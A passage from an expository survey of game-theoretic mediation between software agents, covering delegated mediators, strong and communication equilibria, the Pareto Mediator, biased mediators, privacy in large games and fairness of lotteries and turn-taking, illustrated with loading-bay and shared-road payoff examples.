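| | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second agent doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the first, so the first gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. If the second agent delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Delegating also beats cooperating without the mediator, whatever the second agent does.

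The result depends on how the mediator acts when only one agent delegates. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, an agent that delegated alone would get 0 against a defector, and delegating would be no better than cooperating without the mediator.

Mutual defection without the mediator is still an equilibrium. When the second agent defects on its own, the first gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. This equilibrium is fragile because delegating never lowers the first agent's payoff, and raises it by q on average if the agent thinks the second will delegate with probability q. But two programs that defect by default, and don't account for the possibility that the other might delegate, could keep defecting indefinitely.

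A promise of money can remove the bad equilibrium. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes mediators that don't act for the agents but commit to payments that depend on how the agents play. With suitable promises, such a mediator can make each agent's part in a Nash equilibrium its dominant choice, and it pays nothing if the agents play that equilibrium. Here the mediator could promise 0.1 to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then yield 3.1, 1.1 or 2, depending on what the other agent does, compared with 3, 1 or 1 for defecting. If the agents believed the promise, both would delegate and the mediator would never owe the 0.1.

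### Stability against groups

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its move alone, but two agents might gain by changing their moves together. In 1959 Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one in which no group can change its moves so that every member gains. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, since both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together. Strong equilibria rarely exist in ordinary games, which is why Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators. They call a strong equilibrium of a game with a mediator a strong mediated equilibrium. Joint delegation in the table above is an example, because no outcome gives both agents more than 2.

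Tennenholtz reports two general results for symmetric games, in which an agent's payoff depends on its own move and the others' moves, but not on which agent makes which of the other moves. First, a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff exists whenever the game is balanced, which roughly means that the agents can share the total so that no group could secure more for its members by breaking away. Second, a mediator can protect the highest total against every group of at most k of the n agents if k! (the product of the whole numbers up to k) divides n. With six vans, this covers groups of up to three. With ten, it covers only groups of up to two, although a mediator may be able to protect against larger groups in particular games.

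A deal can be stable against groups and still be unfair. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma delegate to a different mediator. It might cooperate for both 60% of the time, and defect for the first while cooperating for the second the other 40%. The first agent then averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second still delegates, because it would get only 1 by staying out, and the two have no joint alternative that both prefer. This equilibrium is therefore as stable against groups as the one that gives them 2 each.

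### Mediators that see the other agents' moves

In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators with different amounts of information. A fully informed mediator might run on a network router that every agent's move passes through. It can't change the moves of agents that act for themselves, but it can read them before choosing moves for the agents that delegate. An uninformed mediator, like the one in the prisoner's dilemma above, knows only which agents have delegated.

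The extra information helps when two agents need to match. Suppose each gets 1 if they pick the same meeting point and 0 otherwise. If only one agent delegates, an informed mediator can copy the other agent's choice, while an uninformed one would have to guess it. Delegating to an informed mediator is therefore best whatever the other agent does.

An informed mediator can also make outcomes fairer. *Group Dominant Strategies*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, mainly applies its results to games where all agents have the same options and those that pick the same option get the same payoff. Companies choosing between shared machines can fit this description even if their jobs differ in size. In all such games, an informed mediator can bring about the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent, and no group gains by leaving.

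Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also sought a stronger guarantee, that no group of agents would do better by leaving the mediator, whatever the remaining agents did. Agents would then need no assumptions about one another. Uninformed mediators can almost never provide this guarantee, and the prisoner's dilemma is in a sense the only game where they can. Even an informed mediator fails in Chicken. If the first van at the loading bay insists, a mediator that always serves the second van's interests has to yield on its behalf, and the first van gets 9. No outcome gives both vans 9, so at least one would rather insist than delegate to the mediator.

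A mediator can improve the outcome at the bay by threatening vans that don't delegate. It could yield for both vans when both delegate and insist for a van that delegates alone. A van that stays out then faces an insisting opponent and gets at most 3. If each van expects the other to delegate, both do, and each gets 7, compared with 6 3/7 under the best private recommendations. But a van that delegates alone crashes if the other insists, whereas yielding would have given it 3. If a van that stays out always insists, delegating beats yielding only when the other van delegates with probability above 3/7.

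### How much conditional commitment can achieve

Agents can also make their moves conditional on each other without sharing a mediator. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for both spouses, for the same reason that delegating was weakly dominant in the table above.

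Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting move. Each advertisement must state a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might print.

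Under this restriction they prove that, for any game between two agents, a single collection of commitments can support every pair of average payoffs that the agents could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each gets at least the amount it could secure against a hostile opponent. Each agent picks one commitment from the collection or plays the original game without committing, and the Nash equilibria of this larger game produce those payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma the amount each agent can secure is 1, so the theorem covers 2 each, the lopsided 2.4 and 1.2, and even 2.5 and 1.

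Some of these outcomes need a lottery. In another of their examples, two agents can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets nothing. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. They can average 5 each only by drawing lots to decide who relinquishes. The commitments in the proof include a joint draw that neither agent can bias alone.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, separate the effect of delegation from the effect of threats. If an agent leaves a weak intermediary, the intermediary doesn't change how the remaining agents act. Such an intermediary can sustain only coarse correlated equilibria, so in the prisoner's dilemma it can sustain only mutual defection. If the intermediary can threaten to turn the remaining agents against one that leaves, it can sustain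 any outcome that gives each agent at least the amount it can secure on its own, including mutual cooperation.

The same power can help a cartel. Sellers that delegate their prices to one platform may all prefer the result, while their customers pay more. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg therefore ask when even the strongest intermediary changes nothing, and they call such cases enforcement games. In a simple example, two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If only one chooses A, that agent gets 1 and the other loses 2. If both choose B, each loses 1. Choosing A guarantees an agent at least 0, but every outcome other than mutual A has a negative total. Any plan that sometimes departs from mutual A must therefore give at least one agent less than 0 on average, and that agent would refuse to delegate. A regulator can use fines or transfers to turn a market into a game of this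 kind, and these can often be much smaller than the ones needed to make the desired behaviour dominant.

### Proposing and voting on a mediator

In the results so far, somebody has already chosen the mediator's rule. Tewolde and colleagues make that choice part of the game. Each agent proposes a mediator, and the agents then hold an approval vote, in which each can support as many proposals as it likes. The mediator with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random, and each agent then decides whether to delegate to it.

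Their Theorem 1 states that if every agent in a game strictly prefers some combination of moves a to a Nash equilibrium s*, the agents can get the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with mediation. In such an equilibrium, the strategies are best responses to one another from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The theorem also covers contracts with payments between agents, as well as repeated play and reputation if future encounters are likely enough.

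For mediation, the proof uses a mediator μ that plays a if everyone delegates. If only some do, it plays their parts of s*. Every agent proposes μ, approves only μ, and delegates if μ wins. If any other proposal wins, every agent ignores it and plays its own part of s*.

To check that no agent gains by departing from this plan, we start with the last decision. If μ has won and the others delegate, μ plays their parts of s* against an agent that stays out. Since s* is a Nash equilibrium, that agent can get at most its equilibrium payoff, which is lower than its payoff from a. If another mediator has won, the others play s* themselves, so the agent can do no better than play its own part of s*.

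No agent has a reason to support a rival proposal, given what will happen after the vote. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that proposed and approved only its own mediator would create a tie. Half the time μ would win and the agent could get 2, and half the time its own proposal would win and both agents would defect. The agent's average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5.

In the loading-bay game, s* can be the mixed equilibrium, which gives each van 5.4, and a can be mutual yielding, which gives each 7. The theorem's mediator then insists for a lone delegator only 40% of the time. Against an insisting opponent, the lone delegator averages 1.8, compared with 0 under the harsher threat. But the milder threat also makes staying out more attractive, so each van must still believe the other will delegate with a probability of at least 3/7 to break even.

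Tewolde and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria, such as one in which all the agents defect whatever anyone proposes. The good equilibrium also assumes that every agent already has the same μ in mind, and settling on one is itself a coordination problem. The vote makes this easier because the agents learn which proposal has won before deciding whether to delegate. Without it, they would have to choose among several similar mediators and might end up delegating to different ones. In the same work, language models often agreed on a mediator, and they cooperated far more with one than without.

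### Who pays for the punishment

Ten companies share an access road. Each has 1 unit of money and can keep it or spend it on upkeep. Every unit spent on upkeep produces 3 in benefits, split equally among the ten companies, so each gets 0.3 from every contribution, including its own. Each company ends up with 3 if all contribute and 1 if none do. Keeping the money is the dominant strategy, because a company gets back only 0.3 from the unit it contributes.

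A mediator can promise to contribute for all ten companies if all ten delegate, and for none otherwise. If nine delegate and one refuses, everyone ends up with 1. If the mediator had contributed for the nine, each of them would have got 2.7 and the company that refused would have got 3.7. The threat stops a company from free-riding, but if one refuses anyway, through stubbornness or a software fault, each of the nine gets 1.7 less than if the mediator had contributed for them.

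McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, use the term Punishing Mediator for a device that does as much harm as possible to agents that stay out. If one diner on a restaurant booking platform booked alone, it would send all the others to the same restaurant, where most of them would not get a table. Agents that are still learning by trial and error will seldom all delegate at once, so such a mediator would be punishing much of the time. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that their strongest intermediary can also order punishments that hurt the agents carrying them out. Limiting it to punishments those agents could accept would shrink the set of outcomes it can sustain.

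The Pareto Mediator never punishes. Each agent submits a move and says whether it delegates. The mediator works out the payoffs u(s) that the submitted moves s would produce. It then looks for new moves s′ that

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′) over the delegating agents, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for each of them,

while leaving the other agents' moves alone. If fewer than two agents delegate, it changes nothing.

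When two agents delegate in the prisoner's dilemma and both submit "defect", their moves would give them 1 each, so the mediator has them cooperate and they get 2 each. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", their moves would give them 0 and 3. The mediator has to leave these moves unchanged, because no other outcome gives the second agent 3. To benefit, an agent therefore has to submit the move it would make without a deal. McAleer and colleagues prove that in any two-agent game, delegating a move is never worse than making the same move directly. If both agents delegate in an equilibrium without randomisation, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game.

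With more than two agents, this gentle approach can encourage free-riding. Suppose that all ten companies submit "keep" and nine delegate. The Pareto Mediator contributes for the nine, who get 2.7 each, but the tenth gets 3.7 and would get only 3 if it joined. The other nine also have an incentive to leave. The departures can stop when four delegators remain, who get 1.2 each while the six free-riders get 2.2. If one of the four left, contributing would give the other three only 0.9 each, so the mediator would play "keep" for them and everyone would get 1. A free-rider that joined the four would see its payoff fall from 2.2 to 1.5.

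The companies' total in this equilibrium is 18, compared with 10 without a mediator and 30 if all contribute. The punishing rule can reach 30, but a single refusal reduces the total to 10. Which rule is better depends mostly on how likely everyone is to take part. In McAleer and colleagues' simulations, learning agents delegated to the Pareto Mediator much more readily.

### When the assumptions fail

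Tewolde and colleagues assume that the mediator's full plan is public. An agent needs to know what the mediator will do if only that agent delegates, as well as what it will do if both agents delegate. If the agent suspects that the mediator might cooperate on its behalf while the other agent defects, delegating could give it 0 when defecting would have given it 1. Delegating is then no longer weakly dominant, even if the mediator would have protected the agent.

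The mediator also has to identify which agents have really delegated. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma pretends to delegate but keeps control of its move and defects. If this fools the mediator, it cooperates for the honest agent, and the impostor gets 3 while the honest agent gets 0. If the mediator detects the pretence, it defects and both get 1. An impostor that fools the mediator with probability f averages 1 + 2f, compared with 2 for honest delegation, so it does better by cheating whenever f is above one half. A routing mediator is harder to fool in this way, because every move has to pass through it.

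The opposite mistake, treating a real delegator as absent, does less harm. The mediator then defects for the other agent, and if it defects for both, they get 1 each, the same as without a mediator. A designer should therefore prefer a mediator that defects when in doubt, though frequent false alarms would eliminate the gains from cooperation.

Faithful execution is harder for the agents to check from their payoffs. If the operator secretly favours the first agent and, in a fraction e of encounters, defects for it while cooperating for the second, the second agent's average payoff is 2(1 − e). As long as e is below one half, the second agent does better by delegating than by staying out, even if it discovers the fraud, so continued use of a mediator is poor evidence that the mediator is honest.

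Finally, the mediator needs information about the agents' payoffs. The simple rule for the prisoner's dilemma needs only the ranking of the outcomes, but the Pareto Mediator also needs the amounts. If one of the ten companies hardly uses the road and gains only 0.05 from each contribution, it ends up with 0.5 when all ten contribute, half of what it would have kept. A mediator that assumes the usual 0.3 will calculate that the company has gained when it has lost. The company can protect itself by no longer delegating. When McAleer and colleagues ran simulations with wrong payoff estimates, agents stopped delegating, and results fell to roughly their level without the mediator.

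When agents have private information about their payoffs, conditional commitments achieve less. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), Forges proves that agents can reach an outcome only if it gives each of them at least its secure amount, given what it knows, and gives none of them a reason to misrepresent its information. Sometimes no efficient outcome meets these conditions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that agents can reach some of the excluded outcomes if they can also commit to disclosing their private information only when the other side makes a suitable commitment. A van carrying thawing fish could then show its cargo records to a rival that had agreed in advance to let urgent loads go first.

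## Theory: mediators that hear private information

An agent with no cargo records to show can only report how urgent its van's load is. Suppose the loading bay has an early slot and a late slot. Each van's load is urgent with probability 1/2, and only that van's agent knows whether it is.

| | Early slot | Late slot | No slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent van | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary van | 5 | 4 | 0 |

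The operator could ask both agents whether they are urgent, give the early slot to the one that says yes, and toss a coin if their answers match. If both tell the truth, the vans' payoffs add up to 12.25 on average, compared with 10.5 if the operator ignores the reports and always tosses a coin.

But an ordinary van does better by lying. Against an honest rival, it gets 4 by telling the truth if the rival is urgent and 4.5 if the rival is ordinary, or 4.25 on average. By claiming urgency, it gets 4.5 and 5 in the same two cases, or 4.75 on average. Both agents therefore claim urgency every time, and the rule always decides by coin toss.

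The operator can restore honesty by making a false claim risky. When both agents claim urgency, it still tosses a coin for the early slot, but with probability w it gives the late slot to a third company's van, and the loser gets nothing. A false claim now earns 4.75 − w on average, which is no better than the truth once w reaches 1/2. At w = 1/2, an urgent van still does better by being honest, earning 7.75 on average instead of the 4 it would get by denying its urgency. The penalty lowers the vans' average total by 0.25 to 12, which is still 1.5 more than under the plain coin.

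Giving urgent vans less priority would not have worked. Suppose a van that alone claims urgency gets the early slot with probability r. Because every van wants a better chance of that slot, ordinary vans have reason to be honest only when r is at most 1/2, and at 1/2 the reports no longer affect a van's chances. The operator therefore needs a penalty that hurts ordinary vans more than urgent ones. Losing the late slot is such a penalty, since it lowers an ordinary van's payoff by 4 and an urgent van's by only 2.

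### Truth and obedience together

Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the general theory of such rules in the 1980s. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) describes a communication equilibrium, in which the mediator first commits to a rule. The agents then learn their private facts, report to the mediator, receive private recommendations and choose their moves. In equilibrium, each agent does best by reporting truthfully and then following the recommendation, provided the others do the same.

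Let t be an agent's true facts and t′ the others' facts, to which it assigns probability π(t′). Let p(a, s | t, t′) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to this agent and s to the others after those reports. For every false report r, and every plan d for turning recommendations into moves,

Σ π(t′) · p(a, s | t, t′) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ π(t′) · p(a, s | r, t′) · u(d(a), s),

where the sums run over t′, a and s, and u is the agent's payoff given everyone's true facts. The same condition must hold when r equals t, in which case it tests only obedience. If d leaves every recommendation unchanged, it tests only honesty.

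An agent may also lie and then disobey, which theorists call a double deviation. This can benefit the agent even when neither lying nor disobeying would on its own. For example, suppose that an urgent van's fish would spoil before the late slot, so the slot is worth 0 to that van, and that the operator leaves the slot empty instead of giving it to a third van. An honest urgent van gains nothing by staying after the operator turns it away. An ordinary van that had lied would stay, take the empty slot, which is worth 4 to it, and average 4.75 again.

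The revelation principle shows that an operator would gain nothing by using a more elaborate procedure with several rounds of questions. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm explain informally that if agents can reach an outcome through some procedure, they can also reach it by telling the mediator all they know and following its advice. The mediator can work out what each agent would have said in the elaborate procedure, run that procedure internally, and tell each agent the move it would have ended up making. If an agent could gain by lying to this mediator, it could have gained in the elaborate procedure by acting as if the lie were true.

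The principle also covers conversations without a mediator, so communication equilibria set an upper limit on what agents can achieve by talking. Sometimes they can achieve no more than they could without communicating. Dai and Merotto study firms that choose prices and report private facts to a mediator. If the firms' costs are private, no mediator can get useful reports from them. A high-cost firm wants to charge more but gains less from its rivals' high prices because its margin is thinner, so no set of recommendations gives both high-cost and low-cost firms a reason to report honestly. If demand is private, mediation can work, but only if the lowest demand a firm might face is far enough below the average. A firm that reports low demand then accepts lower prices from its rivals in return for learning more about what they will charge.

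### Mediators against arbitrators

In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator. Two parties contest a prize worth 1, which shrinks to θ if they fight. Each party is strong with probability q. A strong party that fights a weak one expects a share p of what remains, and parties of equal strength expect half each. If θ = 0.8, p = 0.75 and q = 0.4, a strong party expects 0.6 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one, while a weak party expects 0.2 from fighting a strong one.

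With these numbers, the best arbitrator gives a strong party 0.575 and a weak opponent 0.425. It splits the prize equally when both report weakness. When both report strength, it imposes an equal split 37.5% of the time and otherwise lets them fight. The risk of a fight removes a weak party's incentive to exaggerate, because it averages 0.47 either way.

A mediator can't impose the 0.575, since a strong party that knows its opponent is weak would rather fight for 0.6. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator therefore proposes 0.6 for the strong party three times out of four and an equal split otherwise, which gives the strong party the same average. A strong party that hears "half each" can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong, and the two are equally likely. A fight is then worth (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, the same as the proposed split, so the party has no reason to refuse.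 Both the arbitrator and the mediator prevent a fight 90% of the time.

If the parties instead make their claims directly to each other, a strong party learns when its opponent is weak and will no longer accept half. Weak parties then gain more by exaggerating, so parties that both claim strength must fight more often to keep weak parties honest. The chance of peace falls to 86.7%. If the parties exchange no information, it is at most 60%.

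Confidentiality adds little in this example, and it helps only if the mediator is willing to quit. When both parties claim to be strong, both would accept an equal split, so a mediator that wants peace will be tempted to propose one every time. Weak parties would then always claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator without that commitment does worse, because the parties would never agree to take part.

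Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objects that a mediator that deliberately lets some talks fail is an automaton, and that nobody would believe a government that threatened to do this while trying to prevent a war. The objection has less force for software, because an operator can program a mediator to quit with a fixed probability, and agents that can check the program have good reason to believe it will quit.

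What the parties learn during mediation also matters if it fails, because they can use that information in the dispute that follows. *Managing a conflict* (Balzer and Schneider, 2021) studies attempts to settle before a court hearing. In the best design, how much a party learns does not depend on what it reported, so no party can get more useful information by lying. Other disputes need several meetings because the parties don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) shows that a mediator who goes back and forth between such parties can always bring them to an efficient settlement, while a single round cannot.

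### Biased mediators

In Kydd's own model, a mediator already knows something about one party and decides what to tell the other. Suppose the mediator's information about whether the second van will back down is right 80% of the time. The first van can offer a large concession, which its rival always accepts, or a small one, which the rival accepts only if it is ready to back down. If the mediator says the rival will back down, the first van offers the small concession, and a standoff follows one time in five. If the mediator says the rival won't back down, the first van offers the large concession and there is no standoff. A mediator that cares only about preventing standoffs will therefore always say the rival won't back down, so the first van has no reason to believe it.

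Now suppose the mediator also gains v whenever the first van gets away with the small concession, and loses c in a standoff. If its information suggests that the rival will back down, honesty brings it 0.8v − 0.2c and a false warning brings 0, so it tells the truth if v is at least c/4. If its information suggests a fight, false reassurance brings 0.2v − 0.8c and an honest warning brings 0, so it tells the truth if v is at most 4c. A credible mediator must therefore favour the van it is advising, but not so much that it would offer false reassurance when a standoff is likely. In Kydd's full model, the rival's cost of fighting can be anywhere in a range, and the mediator's bias has a lower and an upper bound for the same reasons.

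One of Kydd's cases is the Falklands crisis of 1982, when US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had an envoy warn Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentines did not believe it.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove that a mediator with no outside source of information cannot change the outcome of bargaining in which the private fact is a party's own resolve or cost of fighting, whatever the mediator's bias. The mediator usually has to ask the party for this fact, and the party has as much reason to exaggerate to a trusted go-between as to its opponent. They also reanalyse data on international disputes and find no significant effect from mediators that passed on information without an outside source.

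Hörner and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because the private fact in their model is strength, which affects what the opponent would get from a fight. Keeping it secret can therefore persuade the opponent to settle. In Fey and Ramsay's model, one side's cost of fighting doesn't affect what the other side would get from a fight, so the mediator has nothing useful to hide. The loading bay operator also deals with facts that matter only to their owner, but it can give the late slot away, a power that Fey and Ramsay's mediator lacks.

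Others dispute that bias is an advantage. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* finds in both a model and data that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, though it defines bias differently from Kydd. According to *Biased Mediation*, parties with significant private information will accept a mediator whose bias is not too great, and such a mediator can be as effective as a neutral one. Kydd's argument seems strongest for mediators that are free to say what they like. An operator doesn't need to favour anyone to be believed if agents can verify, for example through secure hardware, that it follows a published rule.

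### Disputes that unfold over time

Dispatching agents keep learning new information through the morning, so a mediator may have to collect reports and give advice many times. Zhang and Sandholm model the mediator as an extra player. Whenever an agent has to act, it reports what it knows, the mediator recommends a move, and the agent chooses one. The mediator's probabilities at each step are variables in a linear program, whose constraints ensure that no agent can gain from any pattern of lying and disobeying. The operator can then choose what to maximise, such as the agents' total payoff.

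The program stays manageable because it only has to deter cheating by one agent at a time. It can also ignore reports that contradict an agent's earlier ones, since the mediator would recognise them as lies. In the worst case, its size grows roughly with the square of the game's size, so a computer can find the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time, whereas finding the best correlated equilibrium in games of this kind is NP-hard. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to memory. When a correlation device advises one agent, it cannot use what the others have told it. A mediator that remembers everything can pass information between agents, and its best strategy is also easier to compute.

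The calculation is even easier if agents can stay silent but cannot lie, for example because every report must include a signed cargo record. The program's size then grows almost in proportion to the game's size. In a ridesharing game with two drivers, Zhang and Sandholm's program took 0.19 seconds when drivers could not lie and 7 minutes 43 seconds when they could. The best total payoffs were almost the same (11.49 and 11.46, respectively).

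Proof mattered much more in a game between a smuggler and a sheriff. The best total was 10 if the players could not lie and only 0.82 if they could. It reached 50 if each player had to decide at the start whether to let the mediator play the whole game for it, as a delegated mediator does. When the mediator could pay players to cooperate, the total after payments was 42 even if they could lie.

When agents can prove part of what they know, the method still finds the best equilibrium if any agent that can pass for another type can also send every message that type could send. *Mediated Disclosure* (2026) considers a single sender whose possible messages depend on the truth. The best mediator never does worse than direct disclosure, because a mediator can always pass the message on unchanged.

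### Privacy in large games

With thousands of agents, a mediator can protect itself against manipulation by limiting how much any one report affects the advice to everyone else. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which one agent's move barely changes any other agent's payoff. Even in these games, a single report can have a large effect on the advice to others if the mediator simply computes an equilibrium from the reports.

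In one example, a crowd chooses between the beach and the mountains, and everyone enjoys company. Suppose a mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. With 500 beach lovers and 501 mountain lovers, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover opts out, the remaining numbers are tied, so the mediator sends the others to the mountains, where the mountain lover who opted out can join them and get 10.

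To prevent this, Kearns and colleagues require what they call joint differential privacy. An agent's report may change its own recommendation freely. But if the agent changes its report from t to t′, then for any set S of possible recommendations to the others,

P(S | t) ≤ e^ε · P(S | t′) + δ,

where ε and δ are small. The mediator achieves this by simulating agents that learn to play the game through a method similar to regret matching, and adding random noise to the losses they learn from. If the resulting recommendations are also within α of a correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε + δ + α by opting out or disobeying, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

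The guarantee tightens slowly as the number of agents, n, grows. If each agent's effect on any other is about 1/n, the possible gain shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many agents. With 10,000 agents, 1/n^(1/4) is still 0.1, and other factors loosen the bound further. The method may therefore suit large groups, such as a city's drivers, but it does not help with a dispute between two vans at a bay.

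This result also assumes that the mediator can verify reports, so agents can opt out but cannot lie. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) allows false reports in congestion games, which include many routing problems. The mediator has to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium privately. A private correlated equilibrium is not enough, because an agent that lied might receive a recommendation that revealed something useful about the others' moves. With this method, honest reporting is close to each agent's best choice whatever the others' private facts are. The agents therefore don't need to hold the same beliefs about those facts, whereas in an ordinary communication equilibrium they do.

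### Revealing facts on conditions

Agents that can prove their private facts may not need a mediator at all. If a strong party can prove its strength, it usually will, and its opponent will then take silence as a sign of weakness. But the proof may reveal too much. In an example from *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which a rival could then attack. The country therefore refuses inspections. If the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept, and a strong one goes to war. A delivery van's cargo records could cause the same problem if they proved that its delivery was urgent but also listed its customers.

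Conditional revelation solves this problem. The country reveals everything only if its rival has committed to a fair split and to leaving the weak point alone. If all agents can make such commitments, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least its secure amount. This includes outcomes that would otherwise have rewarded lying, because the facts the agents reveal are verified.

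Programs could make these commitments by reading one another's code. Each program would simulate the other to see whether it reveals its private information and cooperates, and then do the same. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, so each one reveals its information and cooperates unconditionally with some small probability. A program that cheats can exploit this slightly.

In practice, an agent would have to show that it really runs the code it has shared, and the code might contain the secrets. One proposed solution is to put copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they inspect each other and send out only permitted answers. As of 2022, according to the same work, AI systems were not transparent enough for this, and agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments. The agents would also still depend on a third party to build the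 environment and keep it secure, though that party would no longer choose their moves.

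## Theory: lotteries and turn-taking as fair settlements

A coin toss or a rotation needs no private reports, so it can settle a dispute between agents that can't check anything about each other. But the settlement may not be fair. After a toss for the loading bay, one van has 9 and the other has 3, the same result as if the operator had picked a favourite.

### Fairness before and after the draw

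In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a choice of this kind against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Piller recounts the dispute in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Harsanyi assumed that society should rank risky options by their expected value. On that assumption, if it is equally good for either of two people to receive something, tossing a coin between them is no better than giving it to the first. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it is fair.

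The objection depends on whether we judge fairness before or after the draw. Beforehand, a coin toss gives both vans the same prospects, while favouritism does not. Afterwards, both methods leave the same payoffs.

The philosopher John Broome explains the value of the toss through claims, which are duties owed to particular people to give them a good. Fairness, for Broome, means treating equal claims equally. If only one van can unload, the perfectly fair solution is to close the bay to both, but that would be a waste, and Broome also recognises a separate duty to satisfy claims. A lottery is a compromise that gives the claimants equal chances but unequal outcomes, so it is fairer than favouritism but less fair than closing the bay.

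Henning, in *From Choice to Chance*, doubts that morality ever requires a lottery, and rejects the idea that a chance is a substitute for the good itself. If several hungry people want one can of food, giving each of them a can opener before deciding who gets the can doesn't compensate the losers. Similarly, someone awaiting rescue would have no reason to pay for a coin toss if the rescuer had already written down a name, and they thought it equally likely to be theirs or the other person's. Piller replies that Broome's theory never needed chances to compensate the losers, only to be a respect in which we can treat people equally. This answers the can opener objection, but it won't persuade someone who sees no value in equal chances. Henning's view also allows a practical reason to toss a coin between rival companies, which is that a toss both sides can see shows that the operator didn't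 choose the winner, unlike a name in a sealed envelope.

### One toss, ten tosses or taking turns

When a dispute repeats, a settlement can be fair both before and after the coin toss. Suppose the vans meet ten times, with prizes of 9 and 3 each time. They could toss once and let the winner go first in all ten rounds, toss again every round, or toss once and then alternate who goes first.

| Rule | Expected total for each van | Totals after ten rounds | What the agents must check |
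|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for all rounds | 60 | 90 and 30 | One toss |
| A toss every round | 60 | Equal 25% of the time; average gap 15 | Ten tosses |
| Alternation after a toss | 60 | 60 and 60 | One toss, then the order |

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging by final results. For each possible result, we find the equal payoff that would be just as good, then average these payoffs over the possible results. The judge chooses how much inequality lowers the score. One option is to use the geometric mean, the square root of the two totals multiplied together. A single toss then scores 52, a toss every round averages 59.2 and alternation scores 60. Always favouring the first van also scores 52, and Diamond found it unacceptable to rate this the same as a single fair toss. Fleurbaey considers how to add a concern for fair chances to the method. Alternation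 after a toss does well with or without that addition.

Alternation is also the easiest of the three to police, because a van can see from its own log that it has missed a turn. A biased coin is harder to detect. Suppose the coin gives the first van a 60% chance each round. That van will win at least eight rounds out of ten 17% of the time, but with a fair coin it would still do so 5% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 tosses.

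The opening toss still matters a little if the agents value early payoffs more than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now, one in the round after that for 81%, and so on. If the rotation never ends, the two vans' totals are

first: (9 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 61.6

second: (3 + 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 58.4.

Tossing a coin for the first turn gives each van an expected 60, so neither has an advantage before the toss. Afterwards, the gap between them is 3.2, compared with 60 if one toss settled every round.

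Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, describe a refinement by V. Bhaskar that shrinks the remaining gap. Whenever one agent's discounted total moves ahead, the other gets the good turns until it leads. In this example, the first van would go first in rounds one and four, and the second van in rounds two and three. After four rounds the gap would be 0.1, compared with 1.1 under strict alternation. But the order is harder to follow, and the gain is small.

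### When alternation is stable

Neither van gains by breaking the rotation at the bay, no matter how little weight it gives the future, for the same reason that neither gains by defying a coin toss.

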